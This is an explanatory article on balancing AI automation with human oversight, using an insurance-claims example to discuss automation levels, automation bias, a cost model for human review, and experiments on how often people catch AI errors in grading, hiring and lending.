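# Automation and human oversight in AI deployment: where the balance works and where gaps remain

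## What do automation and human oversight mean?

Automation means that a machine or computer system performs, by itself, a function that a person used to perform. This wording is close to that of *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard. Human oversight is any arrangement by which people can check, correct, stop or reverse what such a system does. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) combine the two in different proportions, and they must choose which decisions the system makes alone, which a person approves beforehand and which a person checks later.

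A small insurance claim illustrates the options. A storm cuts the power to a house in Australia, the food in the freezer spoils, and the owner claims A$300. Since July 2025, the insurer Allianz has handled such claims with Project Nemo, a set of seven AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions). The agents check the coverage, verify the weather, screen for fraud and calculate a payout, only for claims under A$500, according to Coverager's trade report *Allianz introduces agentic AI to speed up food spoilage claims*. Suppose the agents produce a score for how likely the claim is to be valid and a recommendation to pay or refuse it.

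### Four places for a person

A person is "in the loop" when they must approve each decision before any payment or refusal goes out. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, Nemo works this way, with experienced staff reviewing every outcome and a human making the final payout decision.

A person who monitors the system and can intervene is "on the loop". The agents would pay or refuse claims by themselves while a supervisor watched, ready to stop a payment or to halt the system if refusals suddenly piled up in one suburb. If the supervisor is inattentive, the system's decision stands, whereas an inattentive approver would delay the claim.

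In after-the-fact review, the decision takes effect first and people check it later by sampling closed files, auditing the system or hearing appeals. The homeowner may wait weeks for money that the insurer wrongly withheld, so this kind of review suits decisions that are easy to reverse. Reviewers also need good records. Allianz and the AI developer Anthropic are building systems that log every decision with its rationale and data sources.

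Some systems run with no human review, leaving people "off the loop". Michigan's unemployment agency came close to this with MIDAS, a fraud-detection system that *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) presents as a cautionary tale. MIDAS flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked. If they didn't answer, it charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those involving a human reviewer. The two figures may cover different kinds of cases, so the difference is not an exact measure of the reviewers' effect, but 44% is still a high error rate for findings that a person reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

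Many organisations mix these arrangements through selective review, sending only some cases to a person, usually those where the system is unsure or the stakes are high. Allianz processed 49.7% of claims in its German pet insurance business with no human step in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. When its automated claims system is uncertain, the case goes to a human expert. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses and asks for more formal and robust processes where the risk to people's rights is high (EDPS, 2026).

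Writers use these terms differently. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in" the loop, including rubber-stampers and people whom others would place "on" it. By contrast, EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on people who can step in before an output takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) takes a wider view and describes at least three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers watch for patterns and may redesign or retrain the system, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. On this view, the adjuster who approves one payment and an analyst who studies a month of Nemo's refusals are both overseers.

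### Degrees of automation

Automation comes in degrees. The best-known scale has ten levels and dates from work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) extended it. The scale applies to the storm claim as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the adjuster does everything |
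| 2 | Lists all the possible decisions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one decision |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the adjuster approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the adjuster vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the adjuster |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the adjuster only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the adjuster only when its programming calls for it |
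| 10 | Acts alone and takes no account of the adjuster |

Approval of each decision is level 5, or level 4 if the adjuster also makes the payment. Monitoring corresponds roughly to levels 6 and 7, and a system that nobody reviews to level 10. After-the-fact review has no level of its own because the scale describes a single decision at the moment it is made, so an insurer can audit last month's files whichever level it chose.

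Parasuraman and colleagues added that a single number for a whole system leaves out too much. They divided the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing a course of action, and acting), and a designer can set a different level of automation for each. In Nemo, the agents do nearly all the gathering and analysis and also calculate the payment. The adjuster becomes involved at the third stage, choosing a course of action.

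The adjuster bases her decision on a file that the agents put together, so if one of them has misread the date on an invoice, she may reason correctly from a wrong fact without noticing. The EDPS warns that organisations tend to regard a decision as human because a person takes the final step, even though the recommendation already depends on a series of automated decisions. If the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which some scholars call "quasi-automation". A process that is level 5 on paper can therefore operate like level 7. The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating on its own and plan its oversight accordingly.

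Designers then have to decide how far to automate each stage. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging this first by the effects on the people involved: their workload, their understanding of the situation, their complacency and their loss of skill. The secondary criteria are the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind when they require a human in the loop. Some, such as slowing a system down or preserving jobs, have little to do with accuracy. Much of the debate about AI oversight concerns three purposes, which people often fail to distinguish.

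One purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. The adjuster may find a factual mistake, a bias against a group of customers, or a sound rule that gives the wrong result in a particular case (the grid operator's data show the power back on by evening, but this street stayed dark for two days). To correct any of these, she needs the power to change the result. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards of success. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails. The second is detecting and overriding the system's wrong outputs. The third is synergy, where the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that the person and system together outperform either alone.

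Another purpose is to give the affected person a human hearing. The homeowner has an interest in putting her case to somebody who can understand it, whether or not the answer changes. Some hold that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues find a more modest version easier to accept, in which the decision-maker is valuable for what they make possible, such as attention to individual circumstances or a real chance to contest the outcome.

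Commentators disagree about whether the listener must also have the power to decide. A contributor to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, insists on it, citing the American case *Morgan v. United States* for the rule that whoever hears must be the one who decides. Otherwise, the contributor argues, people merely collect data for a machine with more authority. Crootof and colleagues argue that someone whose job is to justify a decision needs insight into how the system reached it, but not the ability to change it. The two positions are compatible if explaining a decision and hearing an objection are different services. An employee with no authority can tell the homeowner why the insurer refused her claim, but her objection gets a hearing only if it can reach someone able to act on it.

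The third purpose is to assign responsibility, so that an identifiable person or body has to explain the decision, correct it and bear the consequences. Another Allianz tool, Insurance Copilot, makes recommendations, but the claims handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. Allianz gives responsibility as the reason for this arrangement. Crootof and colleagues consider such responsibility legitimate where the person has the power, information, judgement and time to decide. A person without these is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome they could not affect.

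An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. A careful adjuster who reviews the agents' work from a back office catches errors, but customers get no chance to make their case to her. If her employer makes her sign several hundred files a day, her name will be on every decision, but she will catch very few mistakes. An audit of closed claims may show that the agents have been misreading one brand of receipt. That helps future customers, but it does nothing for a homeowner whose claim wasn't sampled unless the insurer reopens the affected claims.

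People can also be present without serving any of the three. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to EDPS, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

This confusion also affects how oversight is measured. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and the EDPS calls it meaningful when it improves the quality of the system's decisions. Both tests work well for oversight meant to catch errors. Hearings that changed no decisions would score close to zero on either test, although the people heard might value them a good deal.

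### Automation bias and complacency

Reviewers who have both time and authority still miss errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety research, note that studies in aviation and monitoring tasks found two forms of this bias. In the first, people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an adjuster approves a doctored receipt because the fraud screen raised no alarm, even though the altered total is plainly visible. In the second, people follow a wrong recommendation, as when the adjuster refuses a valid claim on the agents' advice even though the file contains a power company notice confirming the outage.

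The forms call for different kinds of attention. To resist a bad recommendation, the adjuster has to weigh it against evidence she already has reason to look at, whereas noticing a missing warning requires her to search without being prompted. An interface that asks her to justify each refusal might help her resist the bad recommendation without helping her notice the doctored receipt.

Automation bias can come from avoiding effort as well as from trusting the AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether reviewers must account for their decisions.

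Complacency is the slackening of a person's checks on a system that has worked well for a long time.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why oversight is hard predates modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied operators of industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and people dealt with whatever went wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that this division of labour undermines itself. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, yet they leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection of difficult ones, and designers give little thought to supporting the person who must do them.

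Automation leaves the operator with two duties, monitoring the process and taking over in an emergency. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. After a long spell of watching the automatic controls, the expert may perform like the novice. Yet the operator needs to be more skilled than average in an emergency, because the process is behaving strangely.

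Knowledge suffers in the same way, because people easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge also observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. An operator who must step in suddenly has no such preparation. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

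Monitoring is in some ways the harder task, though it looks easier. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge's deeper objection was that the operator is given "an impossible task", because the company installed the computer to decide better or faster than the operator and now asks the operator to confirm that it has decided correctly. The operator can judge at most whether the result looks acceptable.

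Her paper bases its argument on earlier studies of process control and aviation, and parts of it apply only loosely to an insurance office. The adjuster has time to reconstruct what happened in a claim, whereas a plant operator may have to act quickly to prevent an explosion. The adjuster can also check some of the agents' work directly by opening the invoice.

The point about practice transfers more easily. Coverager reports that Nemo frees staff to concentrate on complex cases, which is a gain while those staff have years of experience with ordinary claims. Adjusters who join later may have to handle hard cases without having worked through easy ones, and there is some early evidence of skill loss among doctors who use AI. Contrary to the usual business case for automation, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest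 investment in training the people on standby.

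## When is human review worth its cost?

An organisation pays for every case a reviewer checks, but it benefits only when she corrects a mistake. Whether review is worth its cost depends on how common mistakes are, how many of them she finds, how much harm each would have done, and how often she changes a correct decision to a wrong one.

### A simple cost model

Six quantities are enough for a first estimate. The values in the table are illustrative.

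| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Error rate: the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong | 2% |
| d | Catch rate: the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects | 60% |
| f | Wrong-override rate: the share of the AI's correct decisions that she replaces with wrong ones | 0.2% |
| L | Cost of an error that nobody catches | $500 |
| K | Cost of a wrong override | $500 |
| c | Cost of reviewing one case | $4 |

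Review pays when

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·K + c

The left side is the expected saving from one review. The AI is wrong with probability p, the reviewer corrects the error with probability d, and the correction saves L. The right side includes the expected damage from overriding good decisions. The AI is right with probability 1 − p, the reviewer wrongly overrides it with probability f, and that costs K. The organisation also pays c on every case, whatever the reviewer finds.

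Different kinds of error can cause different losses. An insurer that pays an invalid claim loses the payout, while one that refuses a valid claim may lose the customer. In an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) inferred from treatment recommendations that the radiologists gave a false alarm about half the weight of a missed diagnosis.

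Suppose an insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong. A human reviewer corrects 120 of those errors, which saves $60,000, but she also changes about 20 correct decisions to wrong ones, which costs $9,800. The reviews themselves cost $40,000, so the insurer gains $10,200. With a slightly worse reviewer, the insurer would lose money on the reviews.

| Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Saved by corrections | Lost to wrong overrides | Cost of reviews | Net result |
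|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2% | $60,000 | $9,800 | $40,000 | +$10,200 |
| 60% | 1% | $60,000 | $49,000 | $40,000 | −$29,000 |
| 15% | 0.2% | $15,000 | $9,800 | $40,000 | −$34,800 |

Correct decisions outnumber errors 49 to 1, so even a 1% wrong-override rate matters. This reviewer spoils 98 correct decisions while fixing 120 errors, and an insurer that measured only her catch rate would miss the spoiled ones. If she wrongly overrides 0.2% of correct decisions, she has to catch about half of all errors for reviewing every case to break even, and measured catch rates vary widely from task to task.

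Whether human review is worth its cost depends as much on the cost of an error as on the reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues priced a radiologist's time at $10 a patient and worked out who should read each X-ray for a range of costs of a missed diagnosis. When a miss cost less than $100, the cheapest arrangement left almost every case to the AI. When a miss cost far more, radiologists took part in about half the cases. In the insurance example, an error must cost about $400, a hundred times the price of a review, before it is worth checking every decision, because only one decision in fifty is wrong.

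### Checking only the doubtful cases

Most of the $40,000 is spent reviewing claims that the AI decided correctly. Suppose instead that the system gives each decision a confidence score, and that the 1,000 claims with the lowest scores contain 70% of the errors. If the same reviewer checks only those claims, they correct 84 of the 140 errors among them and save $42,000. Wrong overrides cost $860 and the reviews cost $4,000, so the insurer gains $37,140, more than three times the gain from reviewing every claim.

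Selective review corrects fewer errors than full review, 42% compared with 60%. Checking the other 9,000 claims would catch 36 more errors, worth $18,000, but would cost $36,000 in reviews and about $8,900 in wrong overrides.

These results depend on the system tending to be less certain about the claims it gets wrong. If its scores are unrelated to its mistakes, the 1,000 claims contain only 20 errors and the gain falls to $1,020, the same as from reviewing a random tenth of all claims. If the system tends to be confident when it is wrong, and the 1,000 claims contain only ten errors, review loses $1,990.

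Real systems differ a good deal in this respect. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold went to a hypothetical clinician. The researchers set the thresholds on half the cases and tested them on the other half. They computed the reliability of the whole arrangement as

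(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the development cases correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. But to reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct confidence values and met the target only by sending every case to a person.

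These figures generously assume that 90% of reviewed cases end up correct. Chatrath and colleagues also report the lowest review accuracy at which an arrangement still qualifies, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, found a similar dependence in financial paperwork. When tools stated no confidence, reviewers had to check all their output because they had no basis for skipping any of it. Requiring the tools to cite sources and state their confidence cut the share needing review to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within 1% of the output in 17 of 20 configurations. But when the tools summarised real public filings, their stated confidence was nearly useless, scoring 0.520 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

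### Routing each case

Computer scientists study when to use human review as "learning to defer", in which a system learns when to decide a case itself and when to pass it to an expert. David Madras and colleagues introduced the problem in 2018, and later work such as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) handles several experts whose costs vary from case to case. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the basic rule that consulting an expert is worthwhile when it is expected to reduce loss by more than the fee.

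Under the cost model, with the example's figures, an individual claim is worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong is above about 1.7%. That chance averages 14% for the doubtful claims and about 0.7% for the rest, which is why reviewing only the doubtful ones works so well.

A system that decides which cases go to a human reviewer should consider whether the reviewer is likely to do better than the AI, as well as how uncertain the AI is. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that when a person can take only a fixed share of the work, the best policy gives her the cases where her expected advantage over the AI is largest. An insurer that routes claims only by the AI's uncertainty may send reviewers many that nobody can settle from the file, for example because a receipt is too smudged to read.

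With selective review, the insurer also learns whether the AI was right only on the claims that somebody checks, so a fault among the claims the AI was confident about can persist unnoticed for months. The insurer can guard against this cheaply by checking a random sample of those claims. Checking 300 costs $1,200 and should find about two errors if the insurer's estimate of the error rate is right. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm for cases where nobody knows in advance which tasks the AI handles badly. The algorithm uses the results of the checks to shift a fixed review budget towards those tasks.

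No flagging system catches every error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food-benefit payments in which an AI flags likely errors and a person corrects them. Raising the AI's detection rate for detectable errors to 100% did not help with the types of error it could not detect. The results also depended on the reviewer, because flagged cases got no further ordinary review and any error the reviewer failed to correct remained.

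### How much one reviewer can cover

At 30 seconds a case, one person can review 960 cases in eight hours without a break. At that rate, the 10,000 claims would take more than ten days to review, and the 1,000 doubtful ones would take a little over one day.

Thirty seconds is much less time than the worked example allows, however. If a reviewer costs $48 an hour, $4 buys five minutes, and at that pace she covers only 96 cases a day. Hurrying her cuts the cost of a review to 40 cents, but it also cuts the catch rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to estimate by how much. His model treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

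1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a 30-second check finds less than 10%. The hurried reviewer would correct about 19 of the 200 errors. If she still overrode 0.2% of the correct decisions, she would spoil about 20, and the insurer would lose roughly $4,300 even at the lower price.

When reviewers are scarce, their time is worth more than their wage. The insurer loses about $37 on average for each doubtful claim that goes unreviewed, so if doubtful claims are waiting, an hour spent on easy ones costs far more than the reviewer's $48 wage. Wu and colleagues account for this with a "shadow price", a penalty the router subtracts when it considers giving a busy reviewer another case.

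Human review also causes delays when cases arrive faster than reviewers can clear them. If the system sends 1,000 claims a day to someone who can clear 960, the backlog grows by 40 a day and every new claim delays those behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore varies the cost of passing a case to an expert with the length of the queue. An organisation can also shorten the queue by spending more on automation. In *Learning When to Automate* (2026), a more expensive chatbot attempt is more likely to resolve the task without a human. On a busy day it may make sense to review only the most doubtful claims, although an applicant whose claim narrowly misses review has no way of knowing that it might have been reviewed on a quieter day.

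### Why a second check may add little

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors, adding a second with the same catch rate reduces the share missed from 40% to 16% only if their mistakes are independent. The chance that both miss an error is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses an error the first has already missed, which is not 40% if their mistakes are correlated.

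The first reviewer leaves 56 errors in the pile of doubtful claims. A second, independent reviewer would catch about 34 of them, which would save $16,800 and cost another $4,000. But the 56 errors may have survived because the evidence in the file is misleading, and the second reviewer reads the same file. If she catches only a tenth of them, her reviews save $2,800, which is less than they cost.

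Dung and Mai (2025) give an extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which discusses techniques for keeping advanced AI safe. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, the risk stays at 10%, and nine of the safeguards add no protection.

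AI models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

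Majority voting can reduce failures even when the voters' errors overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same test in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority votes among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The benefit of another layer of checking has to be measured on the errors that the existing layers miss.

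People and AI can also share blind spots. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although both had read the same X-ray, and so gave too much weight to their agreement. One remedy is to have a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settle any disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated this procedure by recombining decisions from ten datasets. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Even with separate judgements, when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

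### When the AI improves

Rearranging the cost model gives the error rate at which reviewing everything breaks even:

p = (f·K + c) / (d·L + f·K)

For the first reviewer in the example, this is about 1.7%. If a new version of the AI halves its error rate to 1%, reviewing all 10,000 claims goes from a gain of $10,200 to a loss of $19,900. The reviewer is as good as before but has fewer errors to find, which may also make it harder for her to stay attentive.

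On these averages, the insurer should stop human review. But suppose one of the 100 remaining errors costs $50,000, because the system wrongly marks a customer as a fraudster and cancels her cover shortly before a house fire. Counting that error at $50,000 turns the loss into a gain of $9,800, assuming the reviewer is as likely to catch it as any other. An insurer that estimated L from spoiled food would abandon review and leave the severe error uncaught along with the trivial ones. It could instead have a person review any decision with very high stakes, however confident the system is.

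An organisation may not know that a severe error exists. Lijo calculates that it needs to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the point at which checking is no longer worth its cost in his example. For an error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions, the same calculation gives about 30,000 audits without a mistake.

A more accurate AI may not reduce the errors that reach customers until it is good enough to go unchecked. In Lijo's model, a well-informed worker responds to a more accurate AI by checking for less time, and errors slip through at the same rate. Trusting the AI too much makes the outcome worse. A worker who believes it errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes once somebody has dealt with the extra mistakes. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same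 factor loses only about seven minutes.

Reviewers' incentives may also differ from the organisation's, because reviewers do the work of checking but seldom bear the full consequences of an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who rationally weigh this effort against the consequences, and finds that a more capable AI can lead some of them to delegate more and check less than their employer would choose. In the model, a tiny difference in checking ability can determine whether a worker verifies the AI's output or accepts it unread.

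*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) shows formally that as routine checks improve, an organisation that wants to minimise its expected cost should invest less in human checking skill. Its people then lose skill over time and catch fewer errors if the routine checker breaks down. Bainbridge gave a similar warning about standby operators, but in this economic model the organisation deliberately lets the skill decline because doing so saves money on average.

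### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every harm has a price and that enough small savings can make up for a large loss. This is reasonable for spoiled food, but much less so for a death or a wrongful detention, which no later payment can reverse. An organisation can put a very large L on such harms, but the answer then depends almost entirely on a number somebody made up. It may be more honest to set a hard limit, which the framework from Chatrath and colleagues allows. The organisation then looks for the cheapest arrangement that keeps the probability of a severe event, or the average loss in the worst cases, below a level set beforehand.

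An average error rate can hide unfair differences between customers. A rate of 2% could mean 2% for everyone, or 8% for the tenth of customers whose documents the system reads badly and 1.3% for the rest, and the formula gives the same result in both cases. Selective review can widen the gap if the system is wrong but reports high confidence on the badly read documents, because few of those customers' claims will reach a person. Routing by the size of L would also distribute review unevenly. The most expensive errors tend to involve the largest claims, so people with little property would get the least human attention, even though $300 may matter more to them.

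The model doesn't account for the right to be heard. Like the accuracy-based tests of oversight described earlier, it assigns no value to a hearing that changes no decision, and it also adds the hearing's time to c. An organisation that owes people a hearing has to budget for it separately.

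## How often do people catch an AI's errors in experiments?

The worked example assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors, and she had to catch about half for the insurer to break even on reviewing every claim. Researchers have measured how people perform on tasks with known answers when they work with an AI that is sometimes wrong, but few report what share of the AI's errors people caught. Many compare the accuracy of people using an AI with that of people alone and the AI alone. This shows whether people corrected the AI more often than they wrongly overrode it, but not how often they did either.

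### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Many had several versions, so the pool contained 370 results.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, including accuracy, error and quality. To make them comparable, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of the spread within them:

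g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ is the average score of people working with the AI, M₂ is the average score of the comparison group, s is the pooled standard deviation, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. If test scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of −0.23 means people working with the AI score about 2.3 points lower on average than the comparison group.

On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval for g −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not reach what Gaube and colleagues call synergy. They did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. AI help therefore usually improved people's work, but an organisation able to use only the better performer would on average have done better still.

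The results varied widely, and much depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone (g = 0.46). Adding a person to a more accurate AI led to worse results than the AI achieved alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI.

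| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI misidentified 27 birds in every 100, and people using it misidentified ten, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, the AI made 27 errors in every 100 and people using it made 31. They must have changed at least four of the AI's 73 correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI. The figures are consistent with this, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

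The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as most reviewers do, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better on average (g = 0.19), but there were only 34 results and the difference could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference on average.

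The experiments predate the current generation of language models. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more workplaces may come to resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task. The experiments also leave out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, where working together might help most.

### Teachers and a wrong grade

Most reviewers have to work out the right answer themselves, but Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made that step very easy to isolate the effect of believing that a judgement came from an AI. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise, a grade of 5 out of 10, and a list stating which of the exercise's five answers were correct. They randomly assigned each teacher to read that either a colleague or an AI system had given the grade.

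The teachers were shown a grade of 5, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the work deserved a 2. The teachers then entered the grade they thought fair, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by three points in either version.

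With the harsh grade, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the correct grade when they thought a colleague had marked the work and about 1.6 points when they thought an AI had, a difference of 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance from the correct grade by 0.3 points, or 22%.

When the grade was lenient, the averages were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect in either direction, but a joint analysis found that the AI label mattered more for harsh grades than for lenient ones.

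Teachers corrected the suggested grade too little, whoever they were told had given it. Even with the evidence beside the grade, they removed on average only about half of the three-point error when it was harsh and about a third when it was lenient. Labeling the grade as an AI's made them stay somewhat closer to it.

The label's effect on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but the results don't support the idea that enthusiasm for technology makes someone a better overseer.

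In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou offers an explanation: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers who rated the marker as more able did leave harsh grades further from the correct grade, but they gave those ratings after grading. On average, teachers also rated the AI as less able than a colleague, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh.

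The task leaves out much of what real marking involves. Teachers judged a single exercise, without a record of the AI's past performance or an explanation of its grade. In practice, ambiguous work and tiredness could make teachers rely more on the AI or think harder for themselves.

### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

A reviewer can tell from a single file that work worth an 8 was given a 5. Reviewing a single hiring decision often won't reveal discrimination, because a manager can usually defend choosing one applicant over another, and the bias appears only across many choices.

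In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory AI advice. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained AI models to predict how well each person would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models ignored both.

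In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic ones. The fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Italian and German professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they overrode the fair models' suggestions to suit such preferences. A wrong override can therefore restore a bias that the developer removed.

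Professionals who followed the generic model may have noticed its bias and followed it anyway. They earned more when their chosen applicants performed better, and the generic models were more accurate in the researchers' tests, at about 91% to 92% compared with 84.5%. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. An overseer can catch discrimination only if her employer has told her to treat it as an error even when it is profitable.

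Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran a hiring experiment at the University of Washington with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were well qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to test whether participants were paying attention. Everyone did one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, giving 1,526 usable rounds.

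Without AI, participants choosing for well-paid jobs picked mostly white shortlists 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. An AI with a milder bias, based on how real language models ranked CVs, favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants using it picked mostly white shortlists 75% of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them when the bias was severe.

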